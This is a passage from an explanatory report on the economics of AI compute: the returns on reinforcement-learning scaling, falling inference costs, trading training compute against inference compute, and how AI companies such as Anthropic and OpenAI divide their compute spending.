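Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2 for their own method. At that value, a run achieves 20% of its possible gain with half of C_mid, 50% with C_mid, 80% with twice C_mid and 94% with four times C_mid. Increasing compute from four to ten times C_mid adds only another five percentage points. Beyond that, more compute helps little unless the developer also raises the ceiling.

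When fitted to the early part of a run, the curve predicts the rest well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, which closely followed the prediction up to 100,000. They also fitted it to the first 16,000 chip-hours of a run with a mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, and predicted its progress up to 45,000. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the curve predicts performance on new kinds of task.

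The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In one experiment, small rounding differences between the generating and training software lowered the ceiling, and using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches also raised it but slowed early progress. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so small tests can be a poor basis for choosing a method.

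Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 made learning slower at first but increased the final accuracy, as larger batches did. Model size had a larger effect. Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. RL therefore adds to pretraining and cannot easily replace it.

### From a small extra to half of training

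RL compute grew very quickly after the first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report more than a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Companies rarely publish the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, but xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that Ord reads as putting the two about level. If the chart showed chip time, RL's share of the FLOP was lower. At 10% utilization for RL and 35% for pretraining, equal chip time would give RL less than a third of pretraining's FLOP.

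The starting ratio determines what further growth costs. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, increasing RL tenfold multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Early growth in RL therefore added little to total training compute. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold, while total training compute had at most doubled. He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close.

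### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

Ord's argument that this growth will soon stop being worthwhile starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute per question. Both compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, and cover about a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL was about half as steep, so the same gain took about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. By this rule, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute, and matching the gain from three times more takes about ten times more.

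The second number depends on how one reads the chart. If accuracy rises from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in RL compute, it gains 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times more. Both results are within a factor of three of 10,000.

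Ord also compares o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, as the rule predicts. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 also shows a threefold difference in tokens, but it is weaker evidence because Ord uses the rule itself to infer that GPT-5 had ten times more RL than o3.

However, RL and longer answers are linked. In an earlier analysis of a base model and a reasoning model, Ord found that RL improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed answer length, but that most of the gain came from answers about 30 times longer. RL had taught the model to use the extra tokens. R1-Zero's lengthening answers and the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found at 32,000 tokens fit this account. The 10,000-to-100 rule therefore applies only to models that already have some RL, since a model without it may gain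 little from longer answers.

A company trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it. The table shows how much arithmetic V3 needs to write answers of different lengths after a 1,000-token prompt, using Erdil's figure for attention. It also shows what each answer would cost at R1's price of $2.19 per million output tokens.

| Length of answer | FLOP | Compared with the shortest | Price |
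|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 9.8 × 10¹³ | 1 | $0.002 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 | $0.022 |
| 30,000 tokens | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 101 | $0.066 |
| 100,000 tokens | 8.9 × 10¹⁶ | 910 | $0.219 |

An answer 30 times longer takes about 100 times as much arithmetic because of attention, but at a flat price per token it costs only 30 times as much. Models with more efficient attention need less arithmetic.

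Extra tokens do not always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of further reasoning shrinks considerably as answers get longer, and that models sometimes abandon a correct answer. The best length varied with the difficulty of the problem, and stopping at a moderate length saved a lot of compute with little loss of accuracy. DeepSeek also observed that R1 reasoned for too long about simple questions.

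Longer answers cost money every day, so a popular service can justify a lot of RL even at Ord's exchange rate. Suppose that ten times as much training would improve R1 as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. The extra training would take about 1.3 million H800-hours. On the day that DeepSeek described, decoding took 25,200 chip-hours, so tripling the output would have added at least 50,400 a day. By avoiding that increase, the extra training would have made up for its own chip-hours in 26 days. Another tenfold increase in training, for the same benefit again, would take about nine months to make up for, and the one after that seven years. With ten times the traffic, each of these periods would be a tenth as long.

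Ord concludes that RL scaling is near its limit. He combines his rule with estimates of how inference trades off against training, and calculates that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations would require a millionfold increase in RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs. He thinks companies would have to get further gains mostly from longer answers, which they would pay for with every use.

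### Epoch AI's reply

Replying to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, Denain agreed with much of his argument. He agreed that when a model can solve a task by working for longer, more inference often improves results with less compute than more RL. He also agreed that RL opens up new tasks largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, including their use of software tools. Many of these tasks need more steps, and RL does not seem to fit more steps into the processing of each token.

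His main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that it rests on very little data, just a few points on charts without numbers. The slopes may also depend on details that OpenAI has not published. Better methods can change the slope too. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If the RL slope on Ord's chart doubled, 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference.

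The experiments do not show that such a gain is available at the frontier. As Denain points out, they used far less compute than o1 and o3. They also measured progress towards a fixed ceiling, which for the 8-billion-parameter model was 61% on problems of the kind it had trained on. More compute would not have taken the model past that ceiling. With a B of 2, four times the compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, which sounds far better than 10,000 times, but the ceiling limits how large that gain can be. The results support Denain's point that the slope varies, and also Ord's that a given RL method eventually stops producing gains.

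Denain suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. He thinks developers have since improved it considerably, mostly with better and more varied tasks. They have also put much of their effort into extending RL to new fields, so progress in mathematics alone may understate the gains from RL compute.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that AI companies may no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively. A year later, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, "continues unabated". The trend is evidence against a general slowdown, but it does not show how much of the progress came from RL, pretraining, better methods or longer answers, so Ord's estimate of the return on RL could still be roughly right.

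### The falling price of the same result

Denain's other objection is that the cost of longer answers falls over time. A stronger model can reach the same score with much less reasoning. In the FrontierMath example, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort, and eight months later GPT-5.2 used 5 million at low effort. That drop cut the cost about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year.

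Later in 2026, Epoch AI measured the trend more systematically. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It tracks the cheapest way to reach the score at each date, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) breaks the result down further.

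| Results measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Any level of performance, when first reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That was unusually fast, close to the rate for newly reached performance levels. Costs can also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, they changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

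These are falls in price, and compute per answer may not have fallen as much. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors reach it, which would explain part of the rapid early fall. Cheaper chips probably explain only a small part of the rest. TechSpot reports that the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in about 60 years from 1940, or only about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the saving in compute must therefore come from smaller models, shorter answers and more efficient serving. Developers can train a small model on the reasoning of a large one, as DeepSeek did when it used 800,000 examples to make versions of R1 with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

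AI prices fall more slowly in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a price index from 21,024 list prices and a scale of model ability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, or by 29% to 59% depending on how the index handles errors in the benchmarks. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

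Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score and includes the savings from shorter answers, whereas Zhu averages over all models on sale and looks mainly at the price per token. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model would therefore save much more than Zhu's index suggests. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. They also use token counts from mid-2026 for all earlier months, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

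### The hardest tasks

The cost of doing a fixed task may fall while the cost of the hardest task that a model can do rises. Denain gives the example of a task that the first capable model can complete for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the task will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. By then, newer models may be able to do longer tasks, which again start out expensive. Compute needs may therefore rise for someone who always wants the most difficult work done, even though they fall for someone who wants the same work done each year.

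Zhu's price data show this on a small scale. At a constant level of ability, the price per token fell by 40% a year, but the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year because newer models were more capable. RL adds to the difference because the newest models can use far more tokens on a single task. In the table of answer lengths, lengthening an answer from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the arithmetic by 52. If costs fell 13-fold a year, it would take about a year and a half to offset that increase.

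Denain also expects the decline to slow for some work. A model probably needs a minimum number of parameters to work reliably on long and varied tasks, however well its developer trains it. Small models are weak outside benchmarks, so customers may also save less than the measured declines suggest.

A frontier model needs much more memory per agent than a cheaper model available at the same time. Stewart summarizes an Epoch AI estimate that the memory chips shipped for AI between 2025 and 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once if they all used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion if they all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent running Claude Fable 5, the more capable model, therefore takes up roughly 30 to 60 times as much of the supply.

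## Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same quality with more training compute and less compute per answer, or the reverse. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) estimates how large a trade several methods allow. Overtraining and pruning add training compute to get a smaller model that needs less compute to run. Repeated sampling (trying a question many times) and longer reasoning add compute to each question, so that a model with less training can match one with more.

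| Method | What grows | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | Training, up to 16-fold | Inference, 5-fold |
| Pruning | Training, about 5-fold | Inference, 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, when only a few answers can go forward for checking | Inference, up to 28-fold | Training, 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, when a program can check every answer | Inference, up to a millionfold | Training, 1,000-fold |

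The last row extrapolates well beyond the data, and on an easier set of maths problems extra attempts eventually stopped helping. In 2023 there was too little data to estimate the tradeoff for longer reasoning. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each method to cut either training or inference compute by a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They think combining methods can increase the saving to a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because methods that work in the same way interfere with each other.

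Pruning removes parameters from a trained model. In one version, the developer removes the 20% of remaining parameters closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values, and trains again. After ten rounds, about a tenth of the parameters remain. Because each round trains a smaller model, the process takes only about 4.5 times as much compute as training once. The data came from image models, so the figure may not hold for language models.

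### Smaller models and more text

The cost of overtraining follows from the Chinchilla law. In the fit used earlier, with α = β = 0.353, the penalties for limited size and limited data are equal at the optimum. Making the model s times smaller multiplies the size penalty by s^0.353. To keep the same loss, the developer must shrink the data penalty to 2 − s^0.353 times its old value, which takes

new tokens = old tokens × (2 − s^0.353)^(−1/0.353)

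Training compute changes by the same factor divided by s, and each token of inference takes 1/s as much compute.

To decide whether this is worthwhile, the developer has to count both uses. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimize the total for a given loss:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. The last column below applies this sum to each model size. It shows the D_inf above which a model needs less total compute than the next larger one, as a multiple of the Chinchilla model's training tokens.

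| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token of inference | Use at which it beats the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla optimum | 20 | 1 | 1 | |
| One half | 100 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| One third | 360 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 14 |
| One quarter | 1,300 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 78 |
| One fifth | 5,900 | 12 | 0.20 | 470 |

A model half the compute-optimal size needs only a quarter more training compute to reach the same loss, which is why almost every developer with many users overtrains, meaning it trains a smaller model on more text. Each further reduction in size requires a larger increase in compute, and a model below about a seventh of the compute-optimal size could not reach that loss with any amount of text.

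The best dense model for DeepSeek-V3's training compute would have 167 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. If it handled the 434 billion tokens a day that DeepSeek's service processed, a half-sized model would use less total compute after 12 days, and a third-sized model would use less than the half-sized one after about 110 days. A quarter-sized model would take more than a year and a half to improve on the third-sized one. It would also need 56 trillion training tokens, well above the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. For a service this busy, the supply of text may therefore limit overtraining before the number of users does.

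Sardana and colleagues give similar examples with somewhat different constants. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference would save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 10 trillion tokens of inference, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

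Low utilization during decoding strengthens the case for small models. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilization in training and 1% in decoding, and found that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model serving 2 trillion tokens cost 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality. It used only 1.3% more FLOP than the equally good model that needed the fewest. Busy services achieve much higher utilization than 1% in decoding (DeepSeek's reached 14%), so the true penalty probably lies between 1.3% and 36%.

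Small models keep learning at such high ratios. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and at up to 1,000 for the others. But it fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the lower rows of the table are probably too optimistic.

Developers have increasingly made this trade by training models on more tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and by 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The smallest models have the highest ratios. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had 96 training tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*. The 500-million-parameter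 version trained on 12 trillion tokens, or 24,000 per parameter, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026).

Overtraining can also make a model harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. Their experiments with smaller models suggest that longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any later change. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such loss at 3 trillion tokens, but it had trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter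 model.

If training text runs out, extra compute favours larger models instead of smaller ones. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, find that with a fixed dataset, the best model size and the number of passes through the data both keep growing with compute. Under their scaling law, the best parameter count for 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP is about 7,000 times the Chinchilla count. That is an extreme extrapolation, and the resulting collection of models would be very expensive to run. Still, it shows that a developer short of text may have to choose between the lowest loss and cheap inference.

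### Training a model for many attempts

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each question once. If it has a chance p of being right and makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A smaller model has a lower p but can afford a larger k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask which model a developer should train if it will run this way. (Their paper is separate from the study of rewritten text by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues.) Their "Train-to-Test" scaling laws choose the model size, training tokens and number of attempts together, under two limits:

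6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget per token

The budgets are separate, so compute saved in training cannot be used for more attempts. Under the second limit, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

They build this into the Chinchilla law in two ways. The first adds a penalty for making only k attempts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

G and γ are also constants found by experiment. When k is set to the inference budget divided by 2N, the new penalty grows with N, so a larger model is more capable but also has a larger penalty. The second version predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty. As with reasoning traces, an average success rate can mislead, because extra attempts don't help on questions the model never solves.

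Roberts, Cho and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained 21 of these themselves, all heavily overtrained, and took the other 85 from earlier work on the Chinchilla law. Four of the eight tasks were existing tests of language and school science. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four, each with 1,000 short questions. The table compares the best overtrained model with the best model by the ordinary Chinchilla approach. Both had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. The percentages are pass@k, with the number of parameters in brackets.

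| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |
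| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.30% (901 million) |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The best model was 4 to 24 times smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal model and outperformed it on every task. Estimating training compute as 6ND (six times parameters times tokens) implies that the 37-million-parameter model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. Its inference budget allowed 27 attempts, compared with only one for the 901-million-parameter model.

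The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, though the best models were then somewhat less overtrained. On SciQ, for example, an 84-million-parameter model reached 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for the Chinchilla choice. When the researchers fitted their laws to only the 85 ordinary models, the first version predicted the overtrained models' results with an average error of 2.8% and the second with 8.4%. Both versions somewhat overestimated the overtrained models' performance.

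The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 901-million-parameter baseline had about five training tokens per parameter at this budget, so a model nearer the usual 20 might have narrowed the gap on some tasks. The tests also count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. The forecasts of extreme overtraining extend to budgets of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest run.

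Larger models come out better when training and inference share a budget and the service has many users. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same training text. A model M times larger multiplies both training and inference compute by M. With the same total, the smaller model can therefore multiply its inference compute by

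M + 3 × (M − 1) × training tokens ÷ inference tokens

| Inference tokens, relative to training tokens | Extra inference for the smaller model, with M = 14 |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With little use, most of the compute saved by choosing the smaller model comes from training, and it is enough for hundreds of attempts per question. With heavy use, the smaller model gets only 16 times as much inference. On maths problems, extra inference worked better when questions were easy or use was light, and the larger model usually worked better when questions were hard or use was heavy. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra attempts beat extra training if the system can judge answers well and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

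### Longer reasoning, in tokens and in FLOP

Reasoning models let researchers measure this trade on finished systems. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best ones in each group used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million output tokens instead of 111,300. The paper reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens.

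Longer answers could make up for only so much missing training. Among models released in the same half-year, scores always levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on some benchmarks they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The data are limited, however, because training compute is an estimate for most closed models and each group mixes models of different ages and designs.

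A token also takes less compute on a smaller model. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla ratio, ten times less training compute would mean 3.2 times fewer parameters, so 14 times more tokens would take only about 4.5 times more FLOP, not counting attention. If the models were the same size and differed only in the amount of training text, 14 times more tokens would take 14 times more FLOP.

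For OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, token counts are a fairly good guide to inference compute. The 120b version took nine times as much training compute as the 20b version, but it has 5.1 billion active parameters against 3.6 billion, so each token takes only 1.4 times as much arithmetic. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model scored higher at every token budget. It gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but gained less on tau2-bench, a test of agents. The larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. Each gain is a slope between just two settings of reasoning effort, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

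*EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small devices, shows that a smaller model can use more FLOP than a larger one if it writes longer answers. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote 811 tokens per answer beat a 14-billion-parameter model limited to about 92, but the smaller model used five times as many FLOP. When the larger model wrote 374 tokens, it outperformed the smaller one with about a fifth fewer FLOP.

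Even FLOP counts can make small models look more efficient than they are, because they leave out the work of reading the KV cache, which grows large in long answers. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model has 53 times as many parameters as the 600-million-parameter version, but its cache for 32,000 tokens, at 8 GB, is only 2.3 times as large. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added cache reads to the FLOP count and compared Qwen3 models on competition maths. Below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was a more efficient way to improve results than generating longer answers or making more attempts. Above that size, the reverse was true. For a family of models trained on R1's reasoning, the threshold was 7 billion.

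Sadhukhan and colleagues chose among existing models and did not count training compute. Their result still weakens the Train-to-Test argument for very small models, which counts inference as 2N FLOP per token and relies on very short answers. The result supports overtraining a medium-sized model more than training a tiny one to reason at length.

### Why the two bills might be equal

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Erdil) uses this trade to predict how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose ten times as much training compute allows a tenth as much inference compute at the same quality. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 and 10, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. Switching again, to 100 and 1, would bring the total back to 101. Under this assumption, the total is lowest when training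 and inference use equal amounts of compute.

Other exchange rates change the split. Let T be training compute and I total inference compute, and suppose that ten times more training reduces inference by a factor of 10^g. For small changes, raising T by 1% then lowers I by g%. The extra training costs 0.01 × T and saves 0.01 × g × I. More training is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the cost, so the total is lowest when

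T = g × I

and training's share of the total is g ÷ (1 + g).

| Inference saved by ten times more training | g | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3.2-fold | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 1 | 50% |
| 25-fold | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100-fold | 2 | 67% |
| 10-billion-fold | 10 | 91% |

Training and inference compute differ tenfold only at the extreme exchange rates in the first and last rows. Ruiloba Portilla's factor of 14, measured in tokens, would give training 54% of the compute, and the lower factor of 4.5, measured in FLOP, would give it 40%. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writes that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining, which implies a training share of 50% to 68%. But his figures come from Villalobos and Atkinson, so they are not independent support.

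A small departure from the best split between training and inference raises total compute only slightly. With an exchange rate of one to one, using three times as much compute for one as for the other raises the total by 15% over the best split, and a tenfold imbalance raises it by 74%. A rough balance between training and inference is therefore weak evidence that a company has calculated the best split.

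The rule can be applied to money as well as to FLOP, but the results can differ because a FLOP of inference often costs more. DeepSeek's chips did about 60% as much useful work per hour during inference as during pretraining. At that ratio, if spending on the two were equal, inference would account for only about 38% of the FLOP.

Erdil's own check used a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model with N parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 60 trillion × N FLOP, and generating 36 trillion tokens with it takes 72 trillion × N. The two figures are close, but the comparison assumes that one model of typical size generated all the tokens.

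### When the equal split fails

The argument depends on the exchange rate near the developer's current position, and for overtraining that rate changes quickly. The table of model sizes gives a g of about 3 for the step from the Chinchilla optimum to half that size, and 0.8 for the next step, to a third. For the two steps after that, g falls to 0.4 and then 0.2. A developer that has already shrunk its model to a quarter of the Chinchilla size gains so little from more training that inference should use more than 70% of total compute. Erdil accepts that inference could dominate if developers run out of ways to reduce inference compute, though new methods might extend the range over which the trade is possible.

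The choice also depends on the mix of tasks. A developer usually trains one model for all its users but can reserve extra inference compute for questions where it helps. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more compute on a hard maths problem than on a simple question, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every answer. A company whose users ask mostly easy questions, with a few hard ones whose answers a program can check, may therefore do better with a smaller model and extra inference on the hard questions. If most questions are too hard for the smaller model, the company needs to put more compute into training.

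The largest practical difficulty is that developers must choose the model's size and training length before they know how many people will use it. Suppose the exchange rate is one to one and a company plans to use 1 unit of compute on training and 1 on inference. If demand turns out ten times higher, it uses 1 unit on training and 10 on inference, for a total of 11. If it had known, it could have used about 3.2 on each, for a total of about 6.3. It therefore uses 74% more compute than necessary, and the excess is also 74% if demand is ten times lower than expected.

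Errors of this size are plausible because the number of tokens users consume can grow severalfold in a year. A year of DeepSeek's service at its February 2025 rate would have taken about six times as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. At a one-to-one exchange rate, that would put the total about 43% above the minimum. Demand also depends partly on the choice of model size, because smaller models can answer faster and may, as Sardana and colleagues point out, attract more use than larger ones of the same quality.

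## How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies need compute to train the models they release, run them for users, conduct experiments, generate data, and train models they never release. They rarely publish how they divide compute among these uses, but companies that sell shares to the public must disclose some of their costs. The largest such disclosure is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed on 26 October.

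### Anthropic spends most of its compute on research

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period, to $16.3 billion. The compute expense covers both research and serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the money went to research and development (R&D) and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

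That puts the cost of serving customers below $3.0 billion, or 18% of revenue, which implies a compute margin above 82%. This is plausible, though at the high end of outside estimates. In May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and it later put the margin on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, above 85%, as R&D World reports. At a margin of exactly 70%, serving customers would have taken 55% of the compute budget.

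Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, according to Sacra, which publishes research on private companies. The figures for the other quarters in the table are calculated from the half-year and nine-month totals and Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute for the second quarter.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
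|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | $0.68 |
| January–March 2026 | $3.39 billion | $4.73 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $5.56 billion | $11.56 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | $1.72 |

Spending rose 78% in the last quarter, but capacity probably rose less. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended filing that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more, that $5.0 billion bought as much as $3.3 billion would have under longer contracts. Capacity would then have grown by about 48%, assuming that Anthropic had little short-term compute in the quarter before.

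One large deal suggests how high the premium can be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the payment covered Colossus 1 alone, it would come to $5.70 per H100-hour, about twice the market price in October 2026. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

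### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It based the estimate on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September and journalists later described, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The R&D figure consists of $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The documents gave only $1 billion for research because OpenAI spreads that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI doubled the amount, assuming that OpenAI spreads it over two years.

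MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI took their R&D and inference costs from these accounts, and estimated the same costs for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
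| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $6.0 billion | under $3.0 billion | under 33% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The row for OpenAI in 2025 combines a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion with the roughly even split given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D figure for Anthropic in 2026 assumes that everything not spent on customers went to R&D.

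Z.ai spent very little on inference because it had few paying customers. Its revenue was only $27 million in those six months. But the share spent on inference does not always rise as a business grows. Anthropic's share fell from 40% in 2025 to under a third in the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew much faster than its compute bill. This fall is uncertain because the 2025 figure is based on a reported gross margin of 40%, and the two estimates may not count the same costs.

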